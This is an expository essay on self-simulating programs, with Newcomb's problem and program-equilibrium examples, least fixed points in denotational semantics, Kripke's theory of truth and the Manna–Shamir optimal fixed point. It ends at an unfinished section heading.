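# Programs that simulate themselves: least fixed points, non-termination and decision counterfactuals

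## What goes wrong when a program must run itself to get its answer?

A self-simulating program runs a copy of itself, directly or through another program, to get its own output. Recursion, in which a procedure solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller one, is a simple and common form of this. A harder case arises in decision theory, the study of how a chooser should compare options, when an agent tries to predict a predictor that is predicting the agent. Such a computation may run forever and return nothing, which computer scientists call non-termination. The standard treatment in denotational semantics, the mathematical theory of what programs mean, is to give the program the value "undefined". It is much less clear whether that value helps anyone who wants to know what would have happened had the agent chosen differently.

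The ordinary case comes first. The factorial of a whole number n is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a program can compute it by recursion:

```
factorial(n):
    if n == 0: return 1
    return n * factorial(n - 1)
```

Computing factorial(3) requires factorial(2), which requires factorial(1), which requires factorial(0). The call with 0 returns 1. The waiting calls then finish in reverse order, returning 1 × 1 = 1, 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × 2 = 6. The line that handles n == 0 is the base case, where a recursive program answers without calling itself again. A program can have a base case and still run forever if its calls never reach it. If someone starts this program at −1, it continues to −2 and −3 and never reaches 0.

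Now take a program with no base case at all:

```
agent():
    return agent()
```

The first call can't return until the second does, the second can't return until the third does, and so on, so no call ever returns a value. A real computer eventually runs out of memory for the waiting calls and stops with an error. An idealised computer with unlimited memory would keep running forever, even though the program's syntax is valid and every step succeeds.

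A program can simulate itself without calling itself by name. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that a program can hold its own complete source code, a technique programmers call quining. It can then run that code, and so can any other program with a copy.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The 2010 forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* reduces a decision to two deterministic functions. world() calls agent(), which returns an action, and then world() returns a number that measures how good the outcome is. agent() can read the source code of both functions, and that code already determines which action it will return. But to choose well, agent() has to compare that action with others that it will not return. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to construct the imagined environment "in which a deterministic part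 of the environment does something it doesn't", and say that no one yet had a satisfactory theory of this.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to the philosophical literature and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

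| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing in either column. But a reliable predictor makes the top right and bottom left cells rare, so one-boxers tend to get the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply from defenders of two-boxing, that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality.

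The simplest way to make the predictor reliable is to let it run the agent's code. With 1 for the opaque box alone and 2 for both, the whole problem then fits in a few lines:

```
predictor():
    return agent()

world():
    prediction = predictor()
    act = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    return opaque if act == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The problem uses the agent's action twice, once as the act and once inside the predictor. A 2011 post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes the problem similarly, with one call to agent() to fill the boxes and another to work out the reward. A call site is a place where a program runs another program or itself, so agent() has two call sites here. Since agent() takes no input and uses no randomness, both calls must return the same number. An agent whose code is "return 1" gets $1,000,000, and one whose code is "return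 2" gets $1,000. No agent of this sort can reach the other two cells of the table.

The same program can also be read as a causal model. A structural equation says how one variable is set by others. Write a for the output of the agent's code, p for the prediction, d for the act, B for the contents of the opaque box and U for the payoff:

- p = a
- d = a
- B = 1,000,000 if p = 1, and 0 if p = 2
- U = B if d = 1, and B + 1,000 if d = 2

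The equals sign in these equations has a direction. The prediction determines what is in the box, and adding a million to the box afterwards doesn't change the prediction. An intervention replaces a variable's equation, or a program's output, with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. In the causal graphs that Soares and Fallenstein describe, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this means cutting the links between the agent's action and its causes, setting the action by hand, and tracing its effects.

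Intervening on the agent's act favours two-boxing by $1,000 whichever value its code returns, while intervening on the code's output favours one-boxing by $999,000. Suppose the code returns 1, meaning one-box. If we intervene on the act and set d = 2, the prediction stays at 1 and the payoff is $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than the agent actually gets. If we intervene on the code's output and set a = 2, the prediction and the act both change, and the payoff drops to $1,000. For an agent whose code returns 2, the actual payoff is $1,000, setting d = 1 gives nothing, and setting a = 1 gives $1,000,000.

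Soares and Fallenstein argue for intervening on the output of the decision algorithm, because identical algorithms must produce identical outputs. A causal decision theorist will answer that the agent can't change a prediction that has already been made. The program can't settle this disagreement, but it shows where the two sides differ. The causal decision theorist changes the output only at the call site for the agent's action, while Soares and Fallenstein also change it at the call site for the prediction.

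Readers of the two forum posts noticed that much depends on where the program calls the agent. One commenter on the 2011 post asked whether its two calls were really calls to "different but identical routines", the agent's own thinking and the prediction of it, and added that the proofs fail unless the agent can verify that the two are the same. Another commenter, on the 2010 post, asked what its search for proofs about what each action implies gained over the much simpler method of replacing every call to agent() with a constant, running world(), and keeping the constant that pays best. The author replied "Admittedly, not much", except where world() runs a differently named program that provably gives the same answer as agent(). The simpler method works for the program above. Its two runs return $1,000,000 and $1,000, and neither executes any of the agent's code.

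### How the regress arises

So far nothing loops, because the agent's code has been a bare "return 1" or "return 2". But an agent facing Newcomb's problem would very much like to know what is in the opaque box, and it has the predictor's source code. The obvious plan is to run it:

```
agent():
    if predictor() == 1: return 1
    else: return 2
```

world() runs predictor() to fill the opaque box, and predictor() runs agent(). But agent() has to run predictor() before it can return anything, and predictor() then runs agent() again. The first line of world() therefore never finishes, so the box is neither full nor empty and there is no payoff to report. Neither predictor() nor agent() calls itself directly, and someone who read either one alone would find nothing wrong with it. The predictor is correct about every agent that returns an answer, and the agent would return an answer if the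 predictor worked without running the agent, say by reading a file of past choices.

The regress arises in the version where the predictor exactly simulates the agent and the agent simulates the predictor in turn. When Nozick sets up the story, he asks the reader to imagine a being with a long record of correct predictions but doesn't specify how it makes them, so the regress is not an objection to Newcomb's problem in general.

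An agent can also run the predictor to defy it. Slimepriestess (2022), in *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, imagines an agent, Marion, who takes both boxes if she predicts that the opaque one is full, and only the opaque one if she predicts that it is empty. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it fills the box, so Marion takes both. If it expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, so she takes one. Slimepriestess concludes that when both sides have equal powers of prediction, the reasoning never halts, and that Marion can't win this way but can stop the predictor from winning. A commenter objected that an agent whom the predictor can't predict is no longer facing Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the prediction is good. That seems right about the puzzle, but the two programs can still be written, and they will never halt when run.

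Game theorists met the same loop in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* gives the conventional payoffs, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in a computer tournament that he launched in 1979:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
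| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. In another version, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before it moves. One early solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works, but an extra space in one of the two programs makes them defect against each other.

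The most direct way for a program to respond to its opponent's behaviour, rather than to its source code, is to run the opponent and copy its move. Against a program that always cooperates, the copier cooperates and both get 3. Against one that always defects, it defects and both get 1. When two copiers meet, each runs the other without end, so neither produces a move and the payoff table defines no result. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (2014), call the strategy natural-seeming but reject it because it "leads to an infinite regress when two such agents are pitted against one another". They also describe the game with exchanged source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. The analogy fits copiers because each is both an agent and the other's predictor.

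The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld makes the same point in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, and adds that the copier does well if it is submitted first and the other player then chooses a program in reply. The other player's best reply is a program that cooperates. The copier fails to return an answer only when both programs wait for each other's output. Two copiers have no base case to stop the recursion, and a random one is enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

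The regress can also occur without copying. In a forum discussion of agents that choose by enumerating the worlds they might be in, one participant proposed a lopsided prisoner's dilemma. Each player picks 0 or 1. Player 1 receives 9 times player 2's number, minus their own, and player 2 receives 10 times player 1's number, minus their own. To work out what follows from picking 0, player 1 simulates player 2, who is trying to work out what follows from picking 0 and so simulates player 1. Another participant replied that enumerating worlds doesn't require simulation, because one can list the four pairs of choices with their payoffs. This is true, but the list doesn't show which pair the two programs will produce, and a player who runs the other's program to find out enters the same regress.

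All these programs have a common form. Let f be the rule by which the agent's code turns a prediction into an action. If the predictor did come back with an answer x, the agent would return f(x), and since the predictor's answer just is the agent's output, x would have to satisfy

x = f(x).

A value that satisfies such an equation is a fixed point of f. For the agent that follows the prediction, f(x) = x, so both 1 and 2 are solutions. For Marion, f swaps 1 and 2, so neither is a solution. LaVictoire and colleagues criticize an earlier proposal to settle games between programs by looking for fixed points. They argue that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the proposal doesn't amount to an algorithm.

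A program that must run itself can fail to return even when its equation, x = f(x), has exactly one solution among the ordinary values. For example, an agent might run the predictor, wait for the answer, ignore it and return 1. The only ordinary solution is x = 1, but the agent never gets as far as returning it. So these programs all never return, whether their equations have two ordinary solutions, one or none. Is "never returns" then itself a solution of x = f(x)?

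## How does the least fixed point give such a program a meaning?

The symbol ⊥, pronounced "bottom", stands for the output of a computation that never returns. The agent that follows the prediction and Marion, who defies it, both run the predictor before they do anything else, so if the predictor never returns, neither do they. In symbols, f(⊥) = ⊥, so ⊥ is a solution of x = f(x) for both agents, even though Marion's equation has no solution among the ordinary values.

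The rules that give these agents the value ⊥, meaning "no answer", also give the factorial program its usual values, and the results provably match what happens when someone runs the programs. The logician Dana Scott and the computer scientist Christopher Strachey worked out the approach in Oxford around 1970.

Scott wrote an early account in October 1969, while visiting Strachey's research group, and it circulated privately for more than twenty years. He eventually published it as *A type-theoretical alternative to ISWIM, CUCH, OWHY* (Scott, 1993), with a preface that explains the delay. In the paper he had mocked the untyped lambda calculus, a notation in which a function can take any function as input, including itself, because nobody had found mathematical objects for its expressions to stand for. A month later he found some, using the paper's own method. *Outline of a Mathematical Theory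 of Computation* (Scott, 1970) presented the new model, and *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (Scott and Strachey, 1971) applied the method to programming languages.

### Partial functions and the flat domain

Scott and Strachey start from the difference between numerals and numbers. "2 + 2" and "4" are different expressions for the same number. They wanted each program to stand for a mathematical object in the same way, regardless of the machine that runs it. For a program that takes an input, the natural object is a function. But an ordinary function has a value for every input, and the factorial program never returns a value when given −1.

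A partial function has values for some inputs and none for others. Scott argued that a theory of programs has to allow for partial functions, because nobody can predict in general which programs will loop.

Partial functions are awkward to calculate with because an expression such as g(−1) + 1 may have no value. Scott borrowed a solution from earlier work on recursive functions. He added one extra value, ⊥, and wrote g(−1) = ⊥, so that every function has a value everywhere. Scott and Strachey call ⊥ an "embodiment" of the undefined. It stands for a run that never returns anything, unlike an error message, since a program that prints "undefined" has returned something.

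A flat domain is a set of ordinary values with ⊥ placed below all of them and no other ordering. For an agent that must return 1 or 2, it looks like this:

```
  1     2
   \   /
     ⊥
```

The notation x ⊑ y means "x is below or equal to y". In a flat domain, this holds exactly when x = ⊥ or x = y. Computer scientists read ⊑ as an information order, in which y agrees with x and is at least as defined. The number 1 is not below 2 in this order, despite being smaller, because an output of 1 is not an incomplete version of an output of 2. Scott and Strachey also put a value ⊤ ("top") above all the others, to mean "overdefined", but admitted that its use was less obvious. Scott's 1969 paper had not used ⊤, and it is not needed here.

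The order on values also orders functions. A function g is below a function h if g(n) ⊑ h(n) for every n, which means that h agrees with g wherever g has an ordinary value and may also have ordinary values where g is ⊥. For example, the function that is 1 at 0 and ⊥ everywhere else is below the factorial function. The lowest function is ⊥ everywhere, and is also written ⊥.

### Why computable functions are monotone

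A function f is monotone if x ⊑ y implies f(x) ⊑ f(y). Making the input more defined can make the output more defined, but it cannot make the output less defined or change one defined value to another. Doubling is monotone if 2 × ⊥ = ⊥. A function with f(⊥) = 1 and f(2) = 2 is not monotone, because ⊥ ⊑ 2 but 1 ⋢ 2.

Any function f that a program computes from the value of its input has to be monotone. Suppose the program gets its input by running a second program, and returns 1 even when the second program never returns. It must return after finitely many steps, say a thousand. Now suppose the second program instead runs for a million steps and then returns 2. The first thousand steps are the same in both cases, so the first program returns 1 again, and f(2) = 1. The same argument works for every other input. To return 1 on ⊥ and 2 on 2, a program would have to distinguish a computation that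 never returns from one that is slow, which would solve the halting problem.

For functions between flat domains, this condition is enough. Functions that take other functions as input must meet another condition, because a function is an infinite object and a program can call it only finitely often before returning. Scott illustrates this with a sequence of partial functions. Let gₙ(x) be x for x = 0, 1, ..., n, and ⊥ for every larger x. Each gₙ is below the next, so the sequence is a chain. Its limit, or least upper bound, is the lowest element above every member of the chain. Here the limit is the function g(x) = x, defined for every x.

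Now consider a test H that takes a partial function and returns 1 if the function has an ordinary value at every whole number from 0 up, and ⊥ otherwise. H is monotone, since filling gaps in a function can only move H from ⊥ to 1. But H(gₙ) = ⊥ for every n, while H(g) = 1, so the answer appears only at the limit. No program computes H, because it would have to call its input infinitely often before it could return 1. The theory excludes such cases by requiring functions to be continuous. A continuous function is monotone, and its value at the limit of a chain is the limit of its values along the chain:

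f(⊔ xₙ) = ⊔ f(xₙ)

where ⊔ stands for the least upper bound.

### Kleene's fixed-point theorem

*Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2023) calls an ordered set a "domain" if it has an element ⊥ below all the others and a limit for every chain. Flat domains and sets of partial functions both qualify. The central theorem, named after Stephen Kleene, who also proved the recursion theorem, is as follows.

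**Theorem.** If f is a continuous function from a domain to itself, then x = f(x) has a least solution, and that solution is the limit of

⊥ ⊑ f(⊥) ⊑ f(f(⊥)) ⊑ f(f(f(⊥))) ⊑ ...

The least solution, or least fixed point, is the one that lies below every other solution in the information order. It is usually written lfp f.

1. The sequence is a chain. ⊥ ⊑ f(⊥), because ⊥ is below everything. Applying f to both sides gives f(⊥) ⊑ f(f(⊥)), by monotonicity, and repeating this gives the rest. The chain therefore has a limit, L.
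2. L is a solution. By continuity, f(L) is the limit of f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), and so on. That is the original chain without its first term, and dropping the first term of a chain does not change its limit. So f(L) = L.
3. L is the least solution. Let d be any solution, so d = f(d). Then ⊥ ⊑ d, and applying f gives f(⊥) ⊑ f(d) = d, then f(f(⊥)) ⊑ d, and so on. Every member of the chain is below d. Since L is the least upper bound, L ⊑ d.

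Scott's 1969 paper contains essentially this proof. The theorem also gives a method for finding the least fixed point, which is to start with no information, apply f repeatedly, and collect whatever becomes defined. The factorial program illustrates this method.

Here the unknown is a whole function. Let F be the rule that takes any partial function g and produces a new one:

- F(g)(0) = 1
- F(g)(n) = n × g(n − 1) for every other n

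F itself is not recursive. It describes one pass through the body of the factorial program, with g standing in for the recursive call. Multiplication needs both its numbers, so n × ⊥ = ⊥. A function satisfies the recursive definition exactly when it solves g = F(g). The first three approximations to the least solution come from applying F once, twice and three times to the function that is undefined everywhere:

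| | n = −1 | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| F(⊥) | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| F(F(⊥)) | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| F(F(F(⊥))) | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | 2 | ⊥ |
| Limit | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

F(⊥) has a value only at the base case, n = 0. F(F(⊥)) uses that value to give 1 × 1 = 1 at n = 1, but it has no value at n = 2 because F(⊥) has none at n = 1. The third approximation, F(F(F(⊥))), uses the value of F(F(⊥)) at n = 1 to give 2 × 1 = 2 at n = 2.

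The k-th approximation gives what the program returns if its calls may nest at most k deep. Factorial(3) nests four calls, so its value of 6 first appears in the fourth approximation. No single approximation is the factorial function, but every whole number from 0 up gets its value in some approximation and keeps it in all later ones. At −1 every approximation is ⊥, so the limit is ⊥ too. This matches the program, which calls itself on −2, −3 and so on, and never returns.

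Lennon-Bertrand does the same calculation for a loop that multiplies Y by X and lowers X by 1 while X is positive. The n-th approximation is defined for every starting value of X below n, including negative ones, because the loop stops immediately when X is not positive. So two programs that both compute factorials from 0 up can have different least fixed points, and the difference matches how the programs behave when run from −1.

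### Programs that have only their own output to go on

The program agent(), which only returns agent(), has no input, so the unknown is a single value x from a flat domain and the equation is x = f(x). Kleene's theorem applies as before, but the sequence ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), ... can now change at most once.

**Lemma.** Let f be a monotone function from a flat domain to itself. If f(⊥) = ⊥, then lfp f = ⊥. Otherwise, f is constant and lfp f is that constant.

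To prove this, suppose first that f(⊥) = ⊥. Then ⊥ is a solution, and it is the least one because it is below everything. Now suppose f(⊥) is an ordinary value c. Since ⊥ ⊑ x for every x, monotonicity gives c ⊑ f(x). In a flat domain only c itself is above c, so f(x) = c for every x, and c is the only solution. Monotonicity also guarantees continuity here, because a chain in a flat domain can change at most once, from ⊥ to an ordinary value.

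Lennon-Bertrand sets a similar statement as an exercise but defines "constant" by comparing ordinary inputs only. The definition has to cover ⊥ as well, because otherwise a function that returns 1 on ⊥ and 2 on everything else would count as constant, although it is not monotone.

We can check the lemma by counting. With two ordinary values and ⊥, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions from the domain to itself. If f(⊥) = ⊥, then f is monotone whatever its other two outputs are, which gives 9 functions, all with ⊥ as their least fixed point. The only other monotone functions are the two constant functions that return an ordinary value. The remaining 16 are not monotone, so no program computes them.

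A program whose only source of information is its own output therefore gets an ordinary value only if it returns the same answer whatever that output is, without waiting for it. Factorial avoids this restriction because each recursive call has a different input and, starting from any whole number 0 or greater, the calls end at the base case. But when agent() calls itself, the second call is in the same position as the first.

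Rosendahl (2013), in *Abstract Interpretation as a Programming Language*, separates these two ways of running forever. A definition like f(x) = f(x) is circular, while f(x) = f(x + 1) leads through infinitely many different inputs. The self-simulating agent is an example of the first kind, and factorial at −1 is an example of the second. Rosendahl adds that the circular definition is easy to implement over a domain, because the implementation only has to return the bottom element. So someone who knows f can finish the calculation in one step by checking that f(⊥) = ⊥, although the program itself would run forever. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because working out f(⊥) from a program's code can be as hard as finding out whether the program halts.

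Putting the predictor in a separate program changes little. Newcomb's problem then gives two equations, p = a for the prediction and a = f(p) for the output of the agent's code. The unknown is the pair (p, a). Pairs also form a domain, ordered component by component, and the iteration starts from (⊥, ⊥). If the agent's code is "return 1", the first step gives (⊥, 1). The predictor copies the agent's answer in the second step, giving (1, 1), and nothing changes after that. If the agent runs the predictor and follows its prediction, every step gives (⊥, ⊥). The contents of the opaque box and the payoff depend on a test of the prediction, so they are ⊥ as well.

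### Four one-bit programs

The following programs each return a single bit, 0 or 1:

```
copy():      return copy()
negate():    return 1 - negate()
always():    return 1
shortcut():  return 1 or shortcut()
```

In most programming languages, "or" uses short-circuit evaluation, which means the computer evaluates the left side first and evaluates the right side only if the left is false. A classical solution of x = f(x) is a solution that is an ordinary value, not ⊥.

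| Program | f(0) | f(1) | f(⊥) | Classical solutions | Least fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy my output | 0 | 1 | ⊥ | 0 and 1 | ⊥ |
| Negate my output | 1 | 0 | ⊥ | none | ⊥ |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or my output (short-circuit) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copy corresponds to the agent that follows the prediction, and negate corresponds to Marion, with bits in place of boxes. Their classical solutions differ, but their least fixed points are the same because neither program can return anything until it has its own output.

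Lennon-Bertrand proves by contradiction that copy never returns. If copy could return a value, there would be a shortest derivation, a finite record of evaluation steps, that ends with it doing so. Copy returns a value only if its inner call returns that value, so this derivation must contain a derivation for the inner call. But the inner call is also copy, so the inner derivation is a shorter derivation of the same result, which is a contradiction.

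### Strict and non-strict evaluation

The last program in the table refers to its own output and still returns 1, because short-circuit "or" is not strict on its right side. A strict function returns ⊥ whenever its input is ⊥. Subtraction is strict, which is why negate never returns a value. With short-circuit "or", (1 or ⊥) = 1, because the computer doesn't evaluate the right side when the left side is 1.

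If a language evaluated both sides of an "or" before combining them, 1 or ⊥ would be ⊥, and shortcut() would call itself forever. Both f(0) and f(1) would still be 1, so the only classical solution would still be 1, but f(⊥) would be ⊥, which would make ⊥ the least fixed point. The same is true of the agent that runs the predictor, waits for the answer, ignores it and returns 1. Its function is constant on the ordinary values but gives ⊥ at ⊥, so its least fixed point is ⊥.

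The order of the two sides also matters. Under left-to-right short-circuit evaluation, a program that returns "my output or 1" has to finish computing its own output before it reaches the 1, so it never returns. In ordinary logic, "1 or x" and "x or 1" are equivalent, so the two equations have the same classical solution.

Something similar happens when a program passes its own output to a function. Suppose one(x) returns 1 without using x, and a program returns one(itself). Many common languages compute a function's input before running the function, so the program loops. A call-by-name language passes the input as an unevaluated expression and computes it only if the function needs it, so the program returns 1. The same text can therefore stand for different functions f in different languages, and finding the right least fixed point requires knowing the evaluation rules.

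A computer could also alternate between the two sides of an "or", a step at a time, and return 1 as soon as either side does. With this "parallel or", "my output or 1" would return 1. This operation is a continuous function, and it doesn't contradict the lemma, because the resulting f is constant. But Plotkin (1977) showed that PCF, a small language based on Scott's 1969 logic, can't express parallel or, because a PCF program always has one part that it must evaluate next.

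### Adequacy

So far we have calculated values by iterating a function from ⊥. Running a program is a different process, so we need a proof that the two always agree. Computer scientists call this agreement adequacy, and Plotkin proved it for PCF.

PCF has whole numbers and truth values. Its programs can add or subtract 1, test for zero, choose between two expressions with a conditional, and define functions. The language also has an operator Y for recursion, where Y(f) means "the x such that x = f(x)". As Lennon-Bertrand notes, these features are enough to compute every partial function that any program can compute.

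Plotkin describes the language in two ways. The operational description is a list of rules for rewriting a program step by step until it becomes a constant, meaning a number or a truth value, and the rule for recursion replaces Y(f) with f(Y(f)). The denotational description assigns each expression an element of a domain, which the expression is said to denote, and Y(f) denotes the least fixed point of f. The theorem is that a program evaluates to a constant c exactly when it denotes the same value as c. No constant denotes ⊥, so a program denotes ⊥ exactly when running it never returns a value. (PCF has no rule for subtracting 1 from 0, so a program that gets stuck there also counts as never returning.)

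One direction of the proof is routine, because each rewriting step preserves the program's denotation. For example, replacing Y(f) with f(Y(f)) does so because the value of Y(f) is a fixed point of f. So a program that rewrites to the constant c must denote c.

The other direction must show that no program that denotes an ordinary value runs forever. Plotkin approximates Y by a series of cut-off versions that unroll the recursion a limited number of times and then loop, much like the successive approximations to factorial. When these versions replace Y in a program that denotes c, the resulting values form a chain with limit c. In a flat domain, such a chain must reach c after finitely many steps, so some cut-off version of the program already denotes c. Plotkin shows that this version evaluates to c, and that putting the real Y back does not change the result. The argument depends on Y(f)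 being the limit of a sequence that starts from ⊥, which makes it the least fixed point. Jung (2014), in *Teaching Denotational Semantics*, credits the adequacy theorem with justifying Scott's proposal.

The theorem covers only complete programs that return a number or a truth value, not programs that return functions. A PCF function that loops on every input denotes the function that is ⊥ everywhere, which is the bottom of its domain, but evaluating it still terminates because PCF treats the function's text as a finished result. The restriction is harmless for agents that return an action, which a number can represent.

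The result is also the same if the agent simulates itself from its source code instead of calling itself by name. PCF has no instruction that lets a program read its own code, but by Kleene's recursion theorem a PCF program can hold that code as a number and run an interpreter on it. If the program waits for the interpreter's answer before returning, no copy ever returns. The whole program, including the interpreter, therefore denotes ⊥ by Plotkin's theorem.

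## Why take the least solution and not another?

The least solution has an obvious cost. "Copy my output" has two classical solutions and "negate my output" has none, yet both programs get ⊥. So do the agent that follows the prediction and Marion, who defies it, although a prediction could be right about the first agent and never about Marion. A third program makes the cost look higher still:

```
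either():
    x = either()
    return x or not x
```

Like the agent that waits for the predictor's answer and then ignores it, this program waits for a bit that never arrives, though it would return 1 whichever bit it received. Trying both bits shows that its only classical solution is 1, but its least fixed point is ⊥.

### The case for the least solution

Kleene's theorem guarantees exactly one least fixed point for every continuous f, while there may be two, one or no classical solutions. A rule that gives every program a value needs such a guarantee. But the guarantee alone doesn't justify choosing the least solution, because at least one rival rule also picks exactly one solution every time.

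A better reason is that the least fixed point contains only information that every solution shares. It lies below all the others, so any ordinary value in it appears in them too. Picking 0 or 1 for copy() would require information that the program doesn't contain. The value 1 for either() isn't arbitrary in that way, but the argument for it assumes that the inner call has returned a bit. Kleene's iteration doesn't rely on that assumption, and for either() every stage of it is ⊥.

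The least fixed point also matches what the machine does, as Plotkin's adequacy theorem shows for PCF. Tzameret (2000), in *Fixpoints*, treats it as an upper bound on what programs compute in programming languages in general. Call-by-name languages, which Tzameret says include Haskell and Algol, reach this bound. C and Lisp may loop where the least fixed point has an ordinary value, but they never return an answer that it lacks.

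So the least solution is the right answer to "what will this program return?" The alternatives are answers to other questions about the same equation, some of which are worth asking.

### Truth-tellers and liars

Philosophers study two sentences that correspond to copy() and negate(). The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", is true if it is true and false if it is false, so its truth value solves x = x. The liar, "This sentence is false", gives x = not x. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the philosopher Saul Kripke handled both with a construction much like Kleene's iteration.

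Suppose a learner has not yet applied the word "true" to anything. "Snow is white" already has a truth value, because it is about snow. At the next stage the learner can call that sentence true, then call that verdict true, and so on. Compound sentences can follow Kleene's three-valued rules, under which "A or B" is true once either side is true, false once both sides are false, and otherwise has no value yet. Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it at every later stage, and the process ends in a least fixed point. Kripke called a sentence grounded if it has a value there. The truth-teller and the liar are both ungrounded, because trying to find the value of either one leads back to the same sentence.

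Kripke also studied the other fixed points, which distinguish the truth-teller from the liar. The learner can start by stipulating that the truth-teller is true or that it is false, and the process ends in a fixed point where it has that value. No fixed point gives the liar a value, and Kripke called only such sentences "paradoxical". "Either this sentence or its negation is true" behaves like either(). It has no value in the least fixed point, but it is true in every fixed point that gives it one.

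A fixed point in which the truth-teller is true contains an arbitrary choice. Kripke called a fixed point intrinsic if none of its truth values conflict with those in any other fixed point, and showed that a largest intrinsic one exists. It makes the "either" sentence true and leaves the truth-teller and the liar without a value. Someone who wants as many truth values as possible without arbitrary choices has a reason to prefer the largest intrinsic fixed point to the least fixed point.

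The parallel with programs fails in one place. A sentence which says that infinitely many others are all true becomes true only after all of them have, much as the test H would need infinitely many calls. Kripke's construction therefore has to continue past its first infinite run of stages. No machine could carry it out, so adequacy can't support the least fixed point here. The support comes from grounding, the idea that the truth value of a sentence about truth should trace back to sentences about something else.

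### The optimal fixed point

The computer scientists Zohar Manna and Adi Shamir reached the same rule for programs at about the same time. Charguéraud's *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator* dates their theory to 1975 and gives its definitions. Two partial functions are consistent if they agree wherever both have a value. A solution of a recursive definition is generally consistent if it is consistent with every other solution. The optimal fixed point is the generally consistent solution that has values for the most inputs, and Manna and Shamir proved that it always exists.

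The optimal fixed point is easy to find when a program's result depends only on its own output. Copy has the solutions ⊥, 0 and 1. Since 0 and 1 conflict, only ⊥ is generally consistent. Negate's only solution is ⊥. But either() has the solutions ⊥ and 1, which don't conflict, so its optimal fixed point is 1.

The difference also shows up in functions. Tzameret sets this definition as an exercise, for whole numbers from 0 up:

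f(x) = 1 if x = 0, and f(x + 1) otherwise

Every solution has f(0) = 1. From 1 onwards, the values must all be equal, but they can equal any number or ⊥. Because the solutions differ at every input except 0, the least and the optimal fixed points are both ⊥ from 1 onwards. If we replace f(x + 1) with 0 × f(x + 1), where multiplication evaluates both its arguments, then f must be either 0 at every input from 1 onwards or ⊥ at all of them. The solution with ⊥ is the least fixed point, and the solution with 0 is the optimal one. A machine that starts this program at 1 goes on to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never returns 0.

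A simple formula that satisfies a recursive definition need not be optimal. Tzameret's main example takes two whole numbers, which may be negative:

f(x, y) = y + 1 if x = y, and f(x, f(x − 1, y + 1)) otherwise

To compute f(3, 1), the program first computes f(2, 2) = 3 and then f(3, 3) = 4. To compute f(2, 1), it needs f(1, 2), which needs f(0, 3), and so on without end. The program returns x + 1 when x − y is a nonnegative even number, and otherwise it runs forever. The function that returns x + 1 for all inputs satisfies the definition, but so does the function that returns x + 1 where the program halts and x + 2 everywhere else. To check the second function, take any input on which the program runs forever. The program also runs forever on the inner call, so the function gives that call the value (x − 1) + 2 = x + 1. The outer call is then f(x, x + 1), on which the program runs forever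 too, so its value is x + 2, as required. The two solutions disagree wherever the program runs forever, so the definition does not single out x + 1 as the program's meaning there. The optimal fixed point excludes any value that another solution contradicts, so here it is the same as the least fixed point.

Charguéraud suggests that the optimal fixed point has had little influence on the theory of programs because no algorithm computes it in general. A short construction shows why. Take any program P and define

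g(n) = g(n) if P halts within n steps, and 0 × g(n + 1) otherwise

If P never halts, g is either 0 everywhere or ⊥ everywhere, and the optimal fixed point has g(0) = 0. If P halts after N steps, the equation for g(N) is g(N) = g(N), which any number satisfies. A generally consistent solution must then leave g(N) undefined, which makes g(N − 1) undefined too, and so on back to g(0). A machine that returned the optimal value of g(0) whenever it was defined would therefore confirm non-halting for every program that never halts, which no machine can do.

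Kleene's iteration starts from ⊥ and can reach only the least fixed point. *The convergence of functions to fixedpoints of recursive definitions* (Manna and Shamir, 1977) presents a method that can start from any function and always converges to a fixed point close to it. The method must do more than apply f repeatedly. For negate(), repeated application starting from 0 gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and never reaches ⊥, the only fixed point.

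Mathematicians can still use a definition that nobody can run. Charguéraud is interested in using a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The optimal fixed point works well there because a circular definition has to pick out a function, but no machine has to evaluate it.

### Putting false below true

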